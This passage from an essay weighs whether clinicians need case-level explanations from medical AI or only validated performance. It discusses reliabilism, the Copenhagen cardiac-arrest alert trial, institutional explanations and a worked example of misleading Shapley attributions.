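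A doctor who reads such an explanation may believe she understands the model when she understands only the imitation. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". They think it can do harm, because people turn explanations into stories and become overconfident. The explanations can also be unstable, because changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation for nearly the same image. After a mistake, a neat but inaccurate explanation can mislead investigators.

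Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object in principle to using a second algorithm to explain the first. The user needs a reason to believe that the second algorithm represents the first correctly, and if she cannot examine the second either, she has only moved the problem. This objection goes too far, because a five-term linear formula is easy to examine, and researchers can partly test whether it is faithful by changing an input and checking whether the black box's output changes as the formula predicts. The objection is still right that somebody has to do such tests and that an attractive display is no substitute for them.

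Holm also replies that developers can partly make up for what heat maps leave out by adding text that names the feature in the highlighted area, as exAID does. Holm further argues that a simplified account can still be a real explanation. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps people understand how a gas behaves. Holm admits that explanation methods would have to meet the standards of validated scientific models before they could have the same status. McCradden and Stedman's assessment suggests that the common methods had not met those standards by 2024.

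The premise therefore holds for most current post hoc explanations, as a claim about what researchers have shown so far. It doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models, which Babic and colleagues exclude from their main criticism.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that rigorous validation is a more direct way to reach the goals usually associated with explanations. They caution against requiring explainability but do not want to abolish explanation methods. In a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit models and find their biases. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations and check the odd ones, which a doctor with one explanation and a few minutes cannot do. McCradden and Stedman add that in some experiments explanations made doctors' decisions worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

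### Reliability as a ground for belief

A doctor who cannot see how a model reached its answer still needs some reason to believe it. Durán and Jongsma find one in *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results when a reliable process produces them. Their example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it has produced trustworthy doses most of the time, and not by luck, medical staff are justified in trusting the next dose without knowing how the system calculated it.

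They take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether its results depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- They look at how earlier implementations succeeded or failed.
- Experts in the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma give the most weight to experts, partly because reliability varies from place to place. They note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

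The theory needs some care when applied to screening software. The mole classifier in the earlier example is reliable, but a doctor who believed that every mole it flagged was a melanoma would be wrong about most of them. The classifier's record justifies only the belief that a flagged mole has about a 19% chance of being a melanoma. The doctor needs the classifier's error rates to work out that chance for her own patients.

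The doctor still has no way to tell the flagged lesions apart. A defender of proven performance can answer that the software should report a tested probability for each lesion. If 60 of every 100 lesions with a score of 60% turn out to be melanomas, and 3 of every 100 with a score of 3% do, she can decide which to deal with first without an explanation. This is a good answer, but it doesn't help when the doctor has information that the software lacks, because she cannot tell whether that information should change the probability.

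Durán and Jongsma introduce their theory as one that does not require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability and propose it as an additional indicator. They say that the details need more work. Their paper therefore supports black boxes less firmly than its title suggests.

Durán and Jongsma state that a justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do. If an algorithm correctly identifies a premature baby as having a raised risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and many such babies never develop the infection. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first.

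Holm describes the same gap as a feature of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. A validated output can be one premise, such as that a treatment gives the best chance of survival. Other premises come from the patient's values, such as that she would rather not have a treatment that stops her doing something she loves. Holm thinks doctors are justified in using validated output as a premise, and perhaps obliged to.

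But Holm thinks validation is not always enough. He discusses a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. The system lists the side effects but gives no reason for preferring this treatment to the others. The doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, and Holm thinks they cannot do so properly if the doctor can tell her only that the system is usually right.

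Blackman and Veerapen argue that the doctor doesn't need the system's explanation in cases like this. If she has other knowledge with which to assess the recommendation, she can explain her own reasoning to the patient. If she doesn't, she couldn't assess the system's explanation either and would have to rely on its record anyway. They also point out that patients routinely consent to treatment for idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause.

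The second half of this dilemma is stronger than the first. A doctor who knows a lot about breast cancer may still not be able to tell why the system disagrees with her, and an explanation might show her whether it noticed something she missed. Blackman and Veerapen concede that an explanation might help her assess the output. Holm's objection seems strongest when software recommends major treatment, and weaker when it only flags a mole, because the doctor can remove the mole and a laboratory can settle the diagnosis.

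### Defending a decision in law

A doctor might also want a case-level explanation to help defend her decision in court. McCradden, a specialist in AI ethics, and Stedman, a lawyer, argue that she can defend it without one. Courts ask whether a doctor met the standard of care, which is what a similar doctor with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances. A decision can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. Until case law sets a standard for a particular AI tool, McCradden and Stedman expect courts to consider the whole decision, not just whether the tool was accurate and the doctor followed it.

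In one example, a tool predicts that two patients are equally ready to go home. One lives near the hospital and can easily return. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek care. A wrong prediction would be more dangerous for the second patient, and a court might expect the doctor to have considered that. An explanation of the tool's output would probably not help the doctor, since the relevant facts concern what happens if the tool is wrong.

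McCradden and Stedman's other example is a doctor who types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to get ideas for a diagnosis. Because ChatGPT is not an approved medical device and its maker warns against using it for medical advice, the doctor takes on the liability. They suggest she ask whether a similar doctor without ChatGPT would find the proposed decision reasonable, what other evidence supports it, and how to minimise harm if it is wrong, and they advise doctors to write their reasons down.

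This is legal commentary that no court has to follow, and other authors read the law differently. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites Hacker and colleagues' view that contract and tort law will probably come to require explainability. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) points out that British clinicians must justify their decisions and be open with patients after harm, which is harder when they cannot question the software's output. In Quebec, according to *The Right to Explanation in AI* (2025), a physician may have to explain how a system reached a decision it made entirely by itself. Clinical decision support should normally fall outside that rule.

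McCradden and Stedman's advice works best when the software is one piece of evidence among several. If a doctor discharges a patient mainly because the software recommended it, she will have few other reasons to write down and will have to rely on the evidence that the tool works for similar patients.

### What clinicians must still be told

Even on this position, a hospital cannot simply install a certified system and tell its doctors to trust it. Its defenders ask for a good deal of system-level information:

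- Doctors need to know which task the system is for and which uses nobody has tested. London compares this to the list of conditions for which a doctor can prescribe a drug.
- They need to know whom the testers studied and under what conditions, including other illnesses and the stage of disease. McCradden and Stedman say that doctors need the same facts about a drug, and do not need its mechanism.
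- They need its error rates and a comparison with the care it would replace. London wants tests on several varied sets of data, then prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and repeated audits once the system is in use.
- They need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data left out patients like theirs. Ghassemi made this her main demand for transparency.
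- If the system ranks treatments, they need to know what it ranks them by. Durán and Jongsma worry about software that puts length of life first for a patient who would rather avoid suffering. They want it to offer several suitable options, with the risks and side effects of each supplied by the software or the doctor.

Babic and colleagues would also let doctors change the inputs and see how the output changes. They mention a decision aid that a newborn specialist and prospective parents can use together when a baby may be born at the limit of survival. It shows how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. They offer changing the inputs as an alternative to explaining the model, but a doctor who changes one lab value and sees the predicted risk fall has learned something very close to a counterfactual explanation.

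## The case that certified systems still need explanations

Cinà and colleagues have certified tools in mind when they defend explanations, and they accept almost everything that London and Ghassemi ask for in the way of testing. Their complaint is that the other side treats testing and explaining as alternatives. A hospital can insist on a rigorous evaluation and then decide separately whether the tool should also give reasons. They suggest that software that speeds up the reconstruction of a scan may not need to explain anything. Software that predicts a patient's risk of complications may need to, if doctors are supposed to judge the reasons for the prediction. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.)

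The two aims can still conflict. If the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain, somebody has to choose between accuracy and explainability, and Cinà and colleagues say only that the right choice depends on the case.

They also think trials are less conclusive than their advocates suggest. Participants often differ from ordinary patients, results go out of date, and getting a statistically clear answer takes a lot of time and money. So they would use explanations before the trial, to discard models that make no clinical sense. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a model that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well at Mount Sinai hospital but performed far worse elsewhere. It had been relying on traces left by the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive care patients. Developers could have caught this early by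 looking at what drove the predictions. However, this example only supports explanations for developers, and Ghassemi already recommends them for auditing models, so the case for giving them to doctors on the ward needs a separate argument.

### Machines that need a trained operator

Cinà and colleagues think medical AI should be compared to radiography machines rather than to drugs. Only specialists may operate these machines. An operator must know something about how they work because they can fail in ways that she has to control. AI is arguably more like these machines than like a drug because it can become unreliable when its inputs change, it can depend on coincidences in its training data, and hospitals can deploy the same software very quickly and on a large scale.

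This is a good argument for training, but a radiographer's knowledge is general. She knows what blurs or overexposes an image, and nobody gives her reasons for each picture. The radiography comparison alone therefore supports giving clinicians only general information about the system. Laboratory tests are similar. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* points out that doctors know which chemical reactions a blood test uses but cannot explain an individual result. The paper argues that AI can usually do better, by showing which features mattered for one patient, and that riskier uses will often require such explanations.

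### Reasons a doctor can check

The case for explaining individual predictions depends on whether doctors can do something useful with the explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that they can, because a doctor usually has only intuition to judge whether such an explanation is sensible. Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images, because a named lab value, unlike a highlighted pixel, means something to a doctor.

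A doctor can also compare the explanation with everything else she knows. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, as when a CT scan suggests an infection but blood tests show no raised infection markers. Suppose software predicts a low risk of complications for a patient, and the explanation shows that an abnormal lab result had little effect on the prediction. If the doctor finds that result worrying, she has a specific reason to discount the prediction. Without the explanation, she would know only that she disagreed with the software.

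All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful. A clear label like "glucose" doesn't mean that glucose affected the output as much as the display suggests, and it may make a wrong explanation more convincing. Cinà and colleagues concede that attribution methods can be wrong and that people can deliberately fool them, so they recommend a simple, readable model wherever possible. They also concede that doctors tend to believe explanations that confirm their own views. They propose better training, and argue that widespread misuse of p-values is not a good reason to give up significance testing. Some statisticians do want to give it up for roughly that reason, so the comparison may not convince everyone.

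Another limit is that doctors could catch only some kinds of mistake. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* distinguishes random errors, which come from things like noisy data, from systematic ones, which affect patients unlike those in the training data. According to the paper, explanations should help mainly with systematic errors, because random errors rarely leave a recognisable pattern. The paper also acknowledges that doctors will seldom have time to investigate in depth why they disagree with the software.

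Systematic errors are the ones most worth reporting, though. Cinà and colleagues argue that doctors who check the reasons for individual predictions can find and report faults that affect many patients, including ones nobody foresaw when planning the trial. They give no example of this happening with a certified product. A doctor can report a wrong prediction without knowing the reason for it, but only after finding out that it was wrong. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who saw the software counting asthma as a sign of low risk could have reported the fault without waiting for a patient to deteriorate.

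### Accurate advice that nobody follows

London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy could be the lethal prejudice. Software does not treat anyone, so its accuracy benefits patients only if clinicians understand its advice well enough to act on it. A slightly less accurate model that clinicians can understand may save more people if they act on its advice more often.

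A small difference in how often doctors act on correct flags could be enough for the readable classifier to save more patients. In the clinic with 50 melanomas, the opaque classifier flags 45 and the readable one 42. Suppose the doctors would miss all of these cancers without the software. If they act on a share *a* of the opaque classifier's correct flags and a share *b* of the readable one's, the readable one saves more patients when 45*a* < 42*b*, or when *a* is less than about 93% of *b*. If the doctors acted on all 42 of the readable classifier's correct flags, it would save more patients as long as they dismissed at least four of the opaque one's 45.

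The calculation leaves out false alarms. Doctors who are more willing to follow a readable model may also follow it more often when it wrongly flags a mole, and so remove more harmless moles.

It is also unclear whether readable models get more use. Hatherley and colleagues have no data of their own on patient outcomes and rely on research into algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is stronger among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. But Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, cite an experiment in which explained advice influenced doctors' prescriptions no more than unexplained advice did.

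Hatherley and colleagues say that designers should take clinicians' preferences into account even if those preferences are mere prejudice, because software helps nobody if clinicians don't use it. Someone who favors relying on proven performance could answer that hospitals should try to reduce the prejudice instead. Patients may also favor proven performance. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries, in which members of the public weighed explanations against accuracy. The jurors were less inclined to put explanations first in healthcare than in other fields.

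This argument gives little support to a system like exAID, because Hatherley and colleagues are nearly as critical of post hoc explanations as Babic is. Their example is a breast scan that highlights the areas that most influenced the software's result. Even if those areas look relevant, a doctor who disagrees with the result has little reason to change her mind. The highlighting may show her what led the software to its answer, but she wants to know why the answer is a good one. Hatherley and colleagues argue for inherently interpretable models, so their case depends heavily on how much accuracy is lost by using them.

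### Whether readable models are less accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that choosing a readable model often sacrifices no accuracy. As Hatherley and colleagues report her argument, it applies best to data whose features are already meaningful, such as diagnoses and lab values, which are common in medicine. Once developers have prepared such data well, simple models tend to perform about as well as neural networks. Readability can then improve accuracy, because a developer who can see how the model goes wrong can process the data better for the next version, and that improvement matters more than small differences between algorithms.

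Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless developers had shown that no interpretable model could match them. She and Joanna Radin suggest that an interpretable model may always be possible, and that developers who assume otherwise never try to build one. They cite studies in which researchers built interpretability into image-recognition networks without losing much accuracy.

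*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* gives weight to Rudin's view but argues that older, readable methods do worse than neural networks in many applications, and that some post hoc explanations are probably useful despite her criticism. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) relay London's practical objection that interpretable models often take far longer to train. Even a readable method can produce a model too large to follow easily, as when a decision tree has six thousand branches rather than six.

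Rudin's proposal can work even if she is not right in every case. Developers would have to build a good readable model alongside the opaque one and compare the two. A hospital could ask a vendor for the result and decide whether any difference in accuracy was worth accepting, without assuming that there must be one. The request seems especially reasonable for predictions from health records, where Alattal and colleagues' simple models did well.

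### What the doctor can tell the patient

Patients need reasons for their treatment too, and usually get them from their doctors. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that opaque software leaves doctors with too little to tell them. A patient who later learns that such software recommended her treatment might reasonably ask why, and her doctor could not tell her. Doctors might also start following the software to avoid blame for overruling it. The paper concludes that explainability is an ethical prerequisite for software that supports critical decisions.

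However, the paper asks for less when it discusses informed consent. It compares AI with an MRI scan, where the patient needs to know the core principles and the risks but not every detail. It says doctors should at least be able to explain the software's inputs and outputs and how it learned from examples. This is all system-level information, which a doctor can have even about a black box. Blackman and Veerapen would add that the doctor can give her own reasons for the treatment. The stronger demand makes most sense when she has no independent reasons, for example when the software recommends a drug she would not have chosen.

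Giorgetti and colleagues consider letting the patient choose between a very accurate system that cannot explain itself and a less accurate one that can. Some patients would surely choose the accurate one, but Giorgetti and colleagues doubt that offering this choice is enough to make consent valid until the scientific community has validated such systems as evidence in their own right. They also want doctors to be able to check which studies and guidelines lie behind a recommendation, since courts in the United States and Europe often consider these in malpractice cases. That request is sensible for a chatbot that searches the literature, but it makes little sense for a mole classifier, which doesn't consult any studies.

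### The Copenhagen emergency line

The best evidence that people can fail to act on good advice comes from Denmark. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, dispatchers miss up to 25% of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests during the first emergency call. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the patient's chance of survival, and callers often need someone to tell them to start. In Copenhagen, software analyses each emergency call and recalculates every second the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. If the probability passes a set threshold, the dispatcher sees an alert with no explanation.

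Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested the alerts in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. From September 2018 to December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls, about three-quarters of the total, because the servers were too small and kept going down. It suspected a cardiac arrest in 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. Dispatchers saw the alert for half of these calls, and for the other half the software only recorded it. After removing the false alarms and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, the researchers had 654 confirmed arrests.

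| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet across all the calls it processed, the software on its own detected 85.0% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. It was also about 20 seconds faster on average.

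The trial had less room to show a benefit than those figures suggest. It included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers without an alert recognised 90.5% of these. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible improvement was 9.5. They also had only 654 calls instead of the 712 they wanted. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped a little.

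Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert, so the results don't show that they ignored most of the alerts that mattered. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have caught 54 more arrests, but 32 of those were in the group whose dispatchers saw no alerts. The timing is a clearer sign that the alerts had little effect. Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after an alert they could see and about 22 seconds after one they couldn't.

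An obvious explanation for this, unrelated to opacity, is that only 17.8% of the alerts were right, close to the mole classifier's 19%, whereas the dispatchers' own suspicions were right 55.8% of the time. A dispatcher who has seen four or five false alarms for every real arrest has good reason to trust her own judgment. Blomberg and colleagues want fewer false alarms and say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also note that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and applied what they learned when no alert appeared, which would have hidden some of the alerts' benefit.

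### What an explanation might have changed

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) use this system as a test case and imagine developing it further with and without explanations. Two of them, Blomberg and Christensen, had begun developing the technology and had run the trial.

Without explanations, Amann and colleagues argue, the case for using the software depends entirely on its performance. The developers would have to show that it works for every Danish dialect and accent, because a dispatcher would have no way to notice when it had misinterpreted a caller's speech. Ideally, it would detect unfamiliar speech and make no prediction. Trials are also circular, because dispatchers have to rely on the software during a trial for it to show any benefit, but the trial is supposed to give them the evidence for relying on it. Amann and colleagues would address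 this by teaching dispatchers beforehand how the software works and what its error rates mean in practice.

With explanations, the screen might highlight the words that contributed most to the alert. Suppose a caller says that her husband is making odd snoring sounds, and the dispatcher overlooks this. If the screen highlights "snoring", the dispatcher may remember that gasping or snoring can be a sign of cardiac arrest and ask again about his breathing. If it highlights words that she knows are irrelevant, she can dismiss the alert sooner. However, she would need to interpret the highlighting within seconds. The developers would also have to show that the highlighted words really did contribute most, which is harder because the model is proprietary.

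Amann and colleagues also argue that an unexplained alert does not really support a dispatcher's decision, because if she disagrees with it, she can only obey or ignore it. They call decisions that software narrows in this way "algorithm-driven", a term from the German Data Ethics Committee. They suggest that patients might do better if the dispatchers had no part in the decision, since the software is much better than dispatchers at detecting cardiac arrests.

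This understates what the dispatcher can do. By their own account, her protocol is to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer is better evidence than any highlighted word because it is about the patient rather than the software. An explanation seems more valuable where no such question is available, as when a doctor has to decide about surgery before anyone can know the outcome. Taking dispatchers out of the decision would also mean treating every false alarm as real. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that this would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7% that a city might or might not consider worthwhile.

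The trial shows that accurate software can fail to improve what people do, which supports Hatherley and colleagues' general point. It does not show that explanations would have fixed the problem, because no dispatcher in the trial received one. Hildt (2025) notes that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers didn't follow the alerts. Lack of trust, poor training and false alarms are all plausible reasons. To separate them, researchers would need to add at least a group of dispatchers who saw the same alerts with the words highlighted, and preferably another group who had extra training instead.

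Amann and colleagues oppose a law requiring explanations for every system. They want developers to assess whether each system needs them, based on its users, the time available and its role in the decision.

### Explaining the people behind the system

Theunissen and Browning think that doctors most need to know why they should trust the people who built the system, and that accuracy figures and heat maps both leave this out. They draw a comparison with a surgical consent form, which reassures a patient only because she already trusts the surgeon's long training, licensing and peer oversight. An accuracy figure from a company she knew nothing about would reassure her no more than a consent form from a stranger.

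One proposal is to give doctors an *institutional explanation*. The developers would state what they wanted the system to do, how clinicians contributed to the design, and how it performed when clinicians used it in practice. They would also say which patients and situations they are unsure about, and when the next audit is due. They would state any value judgements in the design, such as how high a risk should trigger a warning.

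In the pneumonia case, this would have meant telling doctors that the predictions assumed the usual care for each kind of patient. Theunissen and Browning argue that a list of the most predictive features would not have helped, because it would have named asthma but included no item for aggressive treatment. They are right that the list could not have supplied the correct interpretation, but seeing asthma on it could at least have prompted a doctor to ask for one.

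Their emphasis on audits is more convincing. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the records company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible because the alternatives at the time were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had changed, and the original case for the algorithm no longer held. A doctor could not have learned this from a heat map or the original accuracy score. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, are a similar case. Their makers understood how they worked but had tested them mostly on white people, and the devices often overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin.

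London could accept nearly all of this, since he also wants varied tests and repeated audits. Much of an institutional explanation is system-level information, with more attention to who made the decisions and why. It also depends on the institution's honesty. A company has an incentive to overstate its own care and competence, and a busy doctor cannot check its account, so a regulator or the hospital would have to do so. Even a good account applies equally to the 45 melanomas and the 190 harmless moles that the classifier flags, so it does not help the doctor tell them apart.

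Theunissen and Browning end with a story about a friend of one of them, whose doctors had removed her cancer after several gruelling rounds of chemotherapy. A machine learning system predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and the staff pressed her hard to accept. They could not tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when it was last evaluated. An institutional explanation would have answered those questions. The staff also could not say what factors the prediction depended on. To learn that, she would have needed an explanation of her own case.

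## The case for brief explanations that leave things out

The patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy could not find out what the prediction about her depended on. One sentence might have told her, such as "Your type of tumour and your age make a recurrence more likely." That sentence would have left out nearly everything the software computed, but some writers on medical ethics think it would be enough, as long as somebody has tested the software thoroughly.

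In *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*, Gerdes (2024) argues that an explanation should be "practical yet non-exhaustive" and should help a doctor and a patient make one particular decision together. Holm calls the two older positions the Validation View, on which testing is enough, and the Explanation View, on which clinicians must also know why the software gave its output. Gerdes sides with the Explanation View but requires less of the explanation.

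### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Complaints about short explanations are often complaints about something other than their length. Imagine a hospital program that predicts a 40% risk that a patient will deteriorate, because he has both a fever and low blood pressure. An explanation of that prediction can have any of these properties:

- **Brief:** it takes little time to read. "Fever and low blood pressure" is brief, and a printout of every weight in the model is not.
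- **Intuitive:** the doctor can connect it with what she already knows. "Unit 212 was highly active" is brief but means nothing to her.
- **Incomplete:** it leaves out something that drove the output. "Low blood pressure" is incomplete, because the fever mattered too.
- **Unfaithful:** it misreports what drove the output. "Advanced age" is unfaithful if the program ignores age.

An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. A ten-page report on every lab value is incomplete if the program's output also depended on the patient's ward. A brief explanation can be complete if the model is simple enough, and an unfaithful one may be very intuitive.

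A doctor can judge for herself whether an explanation is brief and makes sense to her, but someone has to compare it with the model to tell whether it is incomplete or unfaithful. The case for brief explanations is, within limits, a case for explanations that are short, make sense to the doctor and leave things out. Only one version of it, which draws on the philosophy of science, also allows a little unfaithfulness.

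### What testing leaves open

If a regulator has already established the mole classifier's error rates from good evidence, the dermatologist doesn't need fresh proof of them with every patient. She needs to know whether this flagged mole is one of the 45 melanomas or one of the 190 false alarms. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that a model's overall performance may not establish that it is reliable in an individual case. An explanation such as "streaks at the lower edge" helps her judge this mole because she can check that edge herself, whereas a description of the network's layers would not help her.

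This step needs better evidence than a certificate usually provides. Gerdes treats an approximate explanation as sufficient only after developers have analysed how the system performed in the past and tested it prospectively in a randomised trial in a real clinic. Few of the certified devices that Wu and colleagues examined would qualify. For the rest, the general question is still open, and clinicians cannot answer it from a short reason about one patient.

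Gerdes also thinks the amount of explanation can vary with the stakes. At Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital in Denmark, an opaque algorithm scores knee osteoarthritis to help sort patients referred by their general practitioners for an MRI scan. Gerdes considers this a low-risk use, where a lack of explanation may be acceptable. Like Holm, Gerdes thinks a doctor needs more explanation when software recommends a double mastectomy.

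### How people choose causes

People also normally give one another short explanations. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller found that people rarely expect a full list of an event's causes. They pick one or two, depending on what they are comparing the event with. Someone who asks why a house burned down wants to hear about the faulty wiring. The fire needed oxygen just as much, but oxygen is also present in houses that don't burn down.

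A dermatologist wants to know why the software labelled a lesion "melanoma" rather than "nevus" (an ordinary mole), so an explanation can skip the features the two share. But it must address the comparison she has in mind. If she wonders why a program recommends antibiotics today rather than tomorrow, reasons for giving antibiotics at all won't help her much.

Medicine already relies largely on explanations that leave things out. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, observes that patients trust surgeons without understanding every detail of an operation, but need to be able to ask questions and get answers that make sense.

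Miller's findings describe the explanations people give and accept, which don't always help them decide well. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested people's preference for simple explanations in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007). Her participants diagnosed aliens whose two symptoms could come from one disease or two. They favoured the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence about how common the diseases were before they changed their minds. Some of those who chose an unlikely single disease then overestimated how common it was. Older patients often have two illnesses at once, so a doctor may too readily accept a simple explanation with one cause.

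### What scientists leave out

Scientists also use simplified models, and these can still explain things. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this point to defend post hoc methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to a black box's behaviour in a limited set of circumstances. He accepts that such a formula works differently from the black box and sometimes gives a different output, which is the basis for Babic and colleagues' complaint of "ersatz understanding". But he argues that the formula can still give people a significant degree of understanding.

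One of his examples is a model of vampire bats, which have to feed every night. A bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not, which is puzzling if natural selection rewards competition. Biologists explain this by treating the bats as players in a repeated game, in which those who return favours do better in the long run. The model falsely assumes that bats reproduce asexually, that there are infinitely many of them, and that they always interact in pairs. It still shows how sharing can spread, and the false assumptions help by leaving out the many other things that affect bats.

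Philosophers call deliberate misrepresentations like these idealizations. Fleisher describes three signs that a false element in a model is an idealization rather than a plain mistake:

1. It makes the model simple enough for people to follow.
2. It flags factors that make no difference to the result.
3. It suppresses some real causes so that people can concentrate on the ones they are interested in.

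He treats these signs as evidence rather than proof, and also looks for the usual marks of a good model, such as correct predictions. By this standard, "fever and low blood pressure" could be a good idealization of a program with 200 inputs. A doctor can follow it, and because it leaves out haemoglobin, she can infer that haemoglobin hardly mattered for this patient.

But that last inference is safe only if she knows how the software chose what to leave out. Scientists usually know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, and can then switch to the van der Waals equation, which allows for interactions between molecules. A doctor reading a LIME summary seldom knows how different a patient would have to be before the summary no longer applied. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, but tries to distinguish idealizations from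 deceptive explanations.

Fleisher himself says that if a bank tells a rejected loan applicant her income was too low, it has given her a genuine reason only if her income drove the decision. An explanation may simplify how a real cause worked, but it should not name a cause that had no influence.

### The time available

Clinicians also have little time. If the clinic's doctors spent 15 seconds on an explanation for each of the 235 flagged lesions, they would need about an hour. At two minutes each, they would need almost eight hours.

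Grote is concerned about mental effort as well as time. Several kinds of explanation might together give a better picture of a model than one, but he doubts that clinicians could combine them, and he thinks the extra mental load could cause mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer short explanations to long ones, but not to prefer them to no explanation at all, since an unexplained flag takes even less time to read.

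### A correct summary that misleads

Even a summary in which every number is correct can mislead a doctor. Suppose the hospital's program uses only two factors and predicts these risks of deterioration:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 5% | 10% |
| Fever | 10% | 40% |

A patient with both has a predicted risk of 40%, which is 35 points more than a patient with neither. One common way to divide those 35 points between the two factors is to calculate Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together, and the attribution method SHAP is based on them. The calculation adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the prediction:

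- If fever comes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 10%, which is 5 points. Low blood pressure then raises it from 10% to 40%, which is 30 points.
- If low blood pressure comes first, it adds 5 points and fever then adds 30.

Fever therefore gets (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points. Low blood pressure gets the same, and together they account for all 35.

The doctor's screen might read "Risk 40%: fever +17.5, low blood pressure +17.5". This is brief and intuitive, and it correctly reports the Shapley values. Suppose she measures the blood pressure again with a cuff that fits and finds it normal. She would naturally subtract 17.5 points and expect a risk of 22.5%. But the program would now predict 10%, because removing either factor alone lowers the prediction by 30 points. If the hospital closely monitors patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, she would keep this patient under close monitoring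 even though the program's prediction had fallen below that threshold.

She could also make the opposite mistake. Let *x* be the predicted risk, in per cent, for a patient with exactly one of the two factors. Each factor's share is then ½[(*x* − 5) + (40 − *x*)], and because *x* cancels out, the answer is always 17.5. Very different programs would therefore give her the same summary:

| Predicted risk with only one factor | Points for each factor | Fall in the prediction if one factor is absent |
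|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 30 points |
| 22.5% | 17.5 | 17.5 points |
| 40% | 17.5 | none |

In the last row, either factor alone produces a prediction of 40%. A normal blood pressure reading should not reassure the doctor at all, although the summary suggests it should.

The summary leaves out what the predicted risk would be if one factor were absent, so the doctor has to guess. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of mistake, in which people infer something incorrect that wasn't in the explanation. It proposes pairing explanations so that one makes up for what another lacks. Here, one extra sentence would be enough: "Most of the increase comes from having both; with only one, the predicted risk would be 10%." Fever alone adds 5 points, low blood pressure alone adds 5, and the combination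 adds the remaining 25.

The summary of a larger model is harder to repair. Ten factors form 45 pairs, so somebody has to decide which combinations to mention. Software also needs a rule for what "without fever" means, because most models require a value for every input. The extra sentence also describes only the prediction. A drug that lowers the patient's temperature might reduce the predicted risk without treating the infection that caused the fever.

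### An experiment with music recommendations

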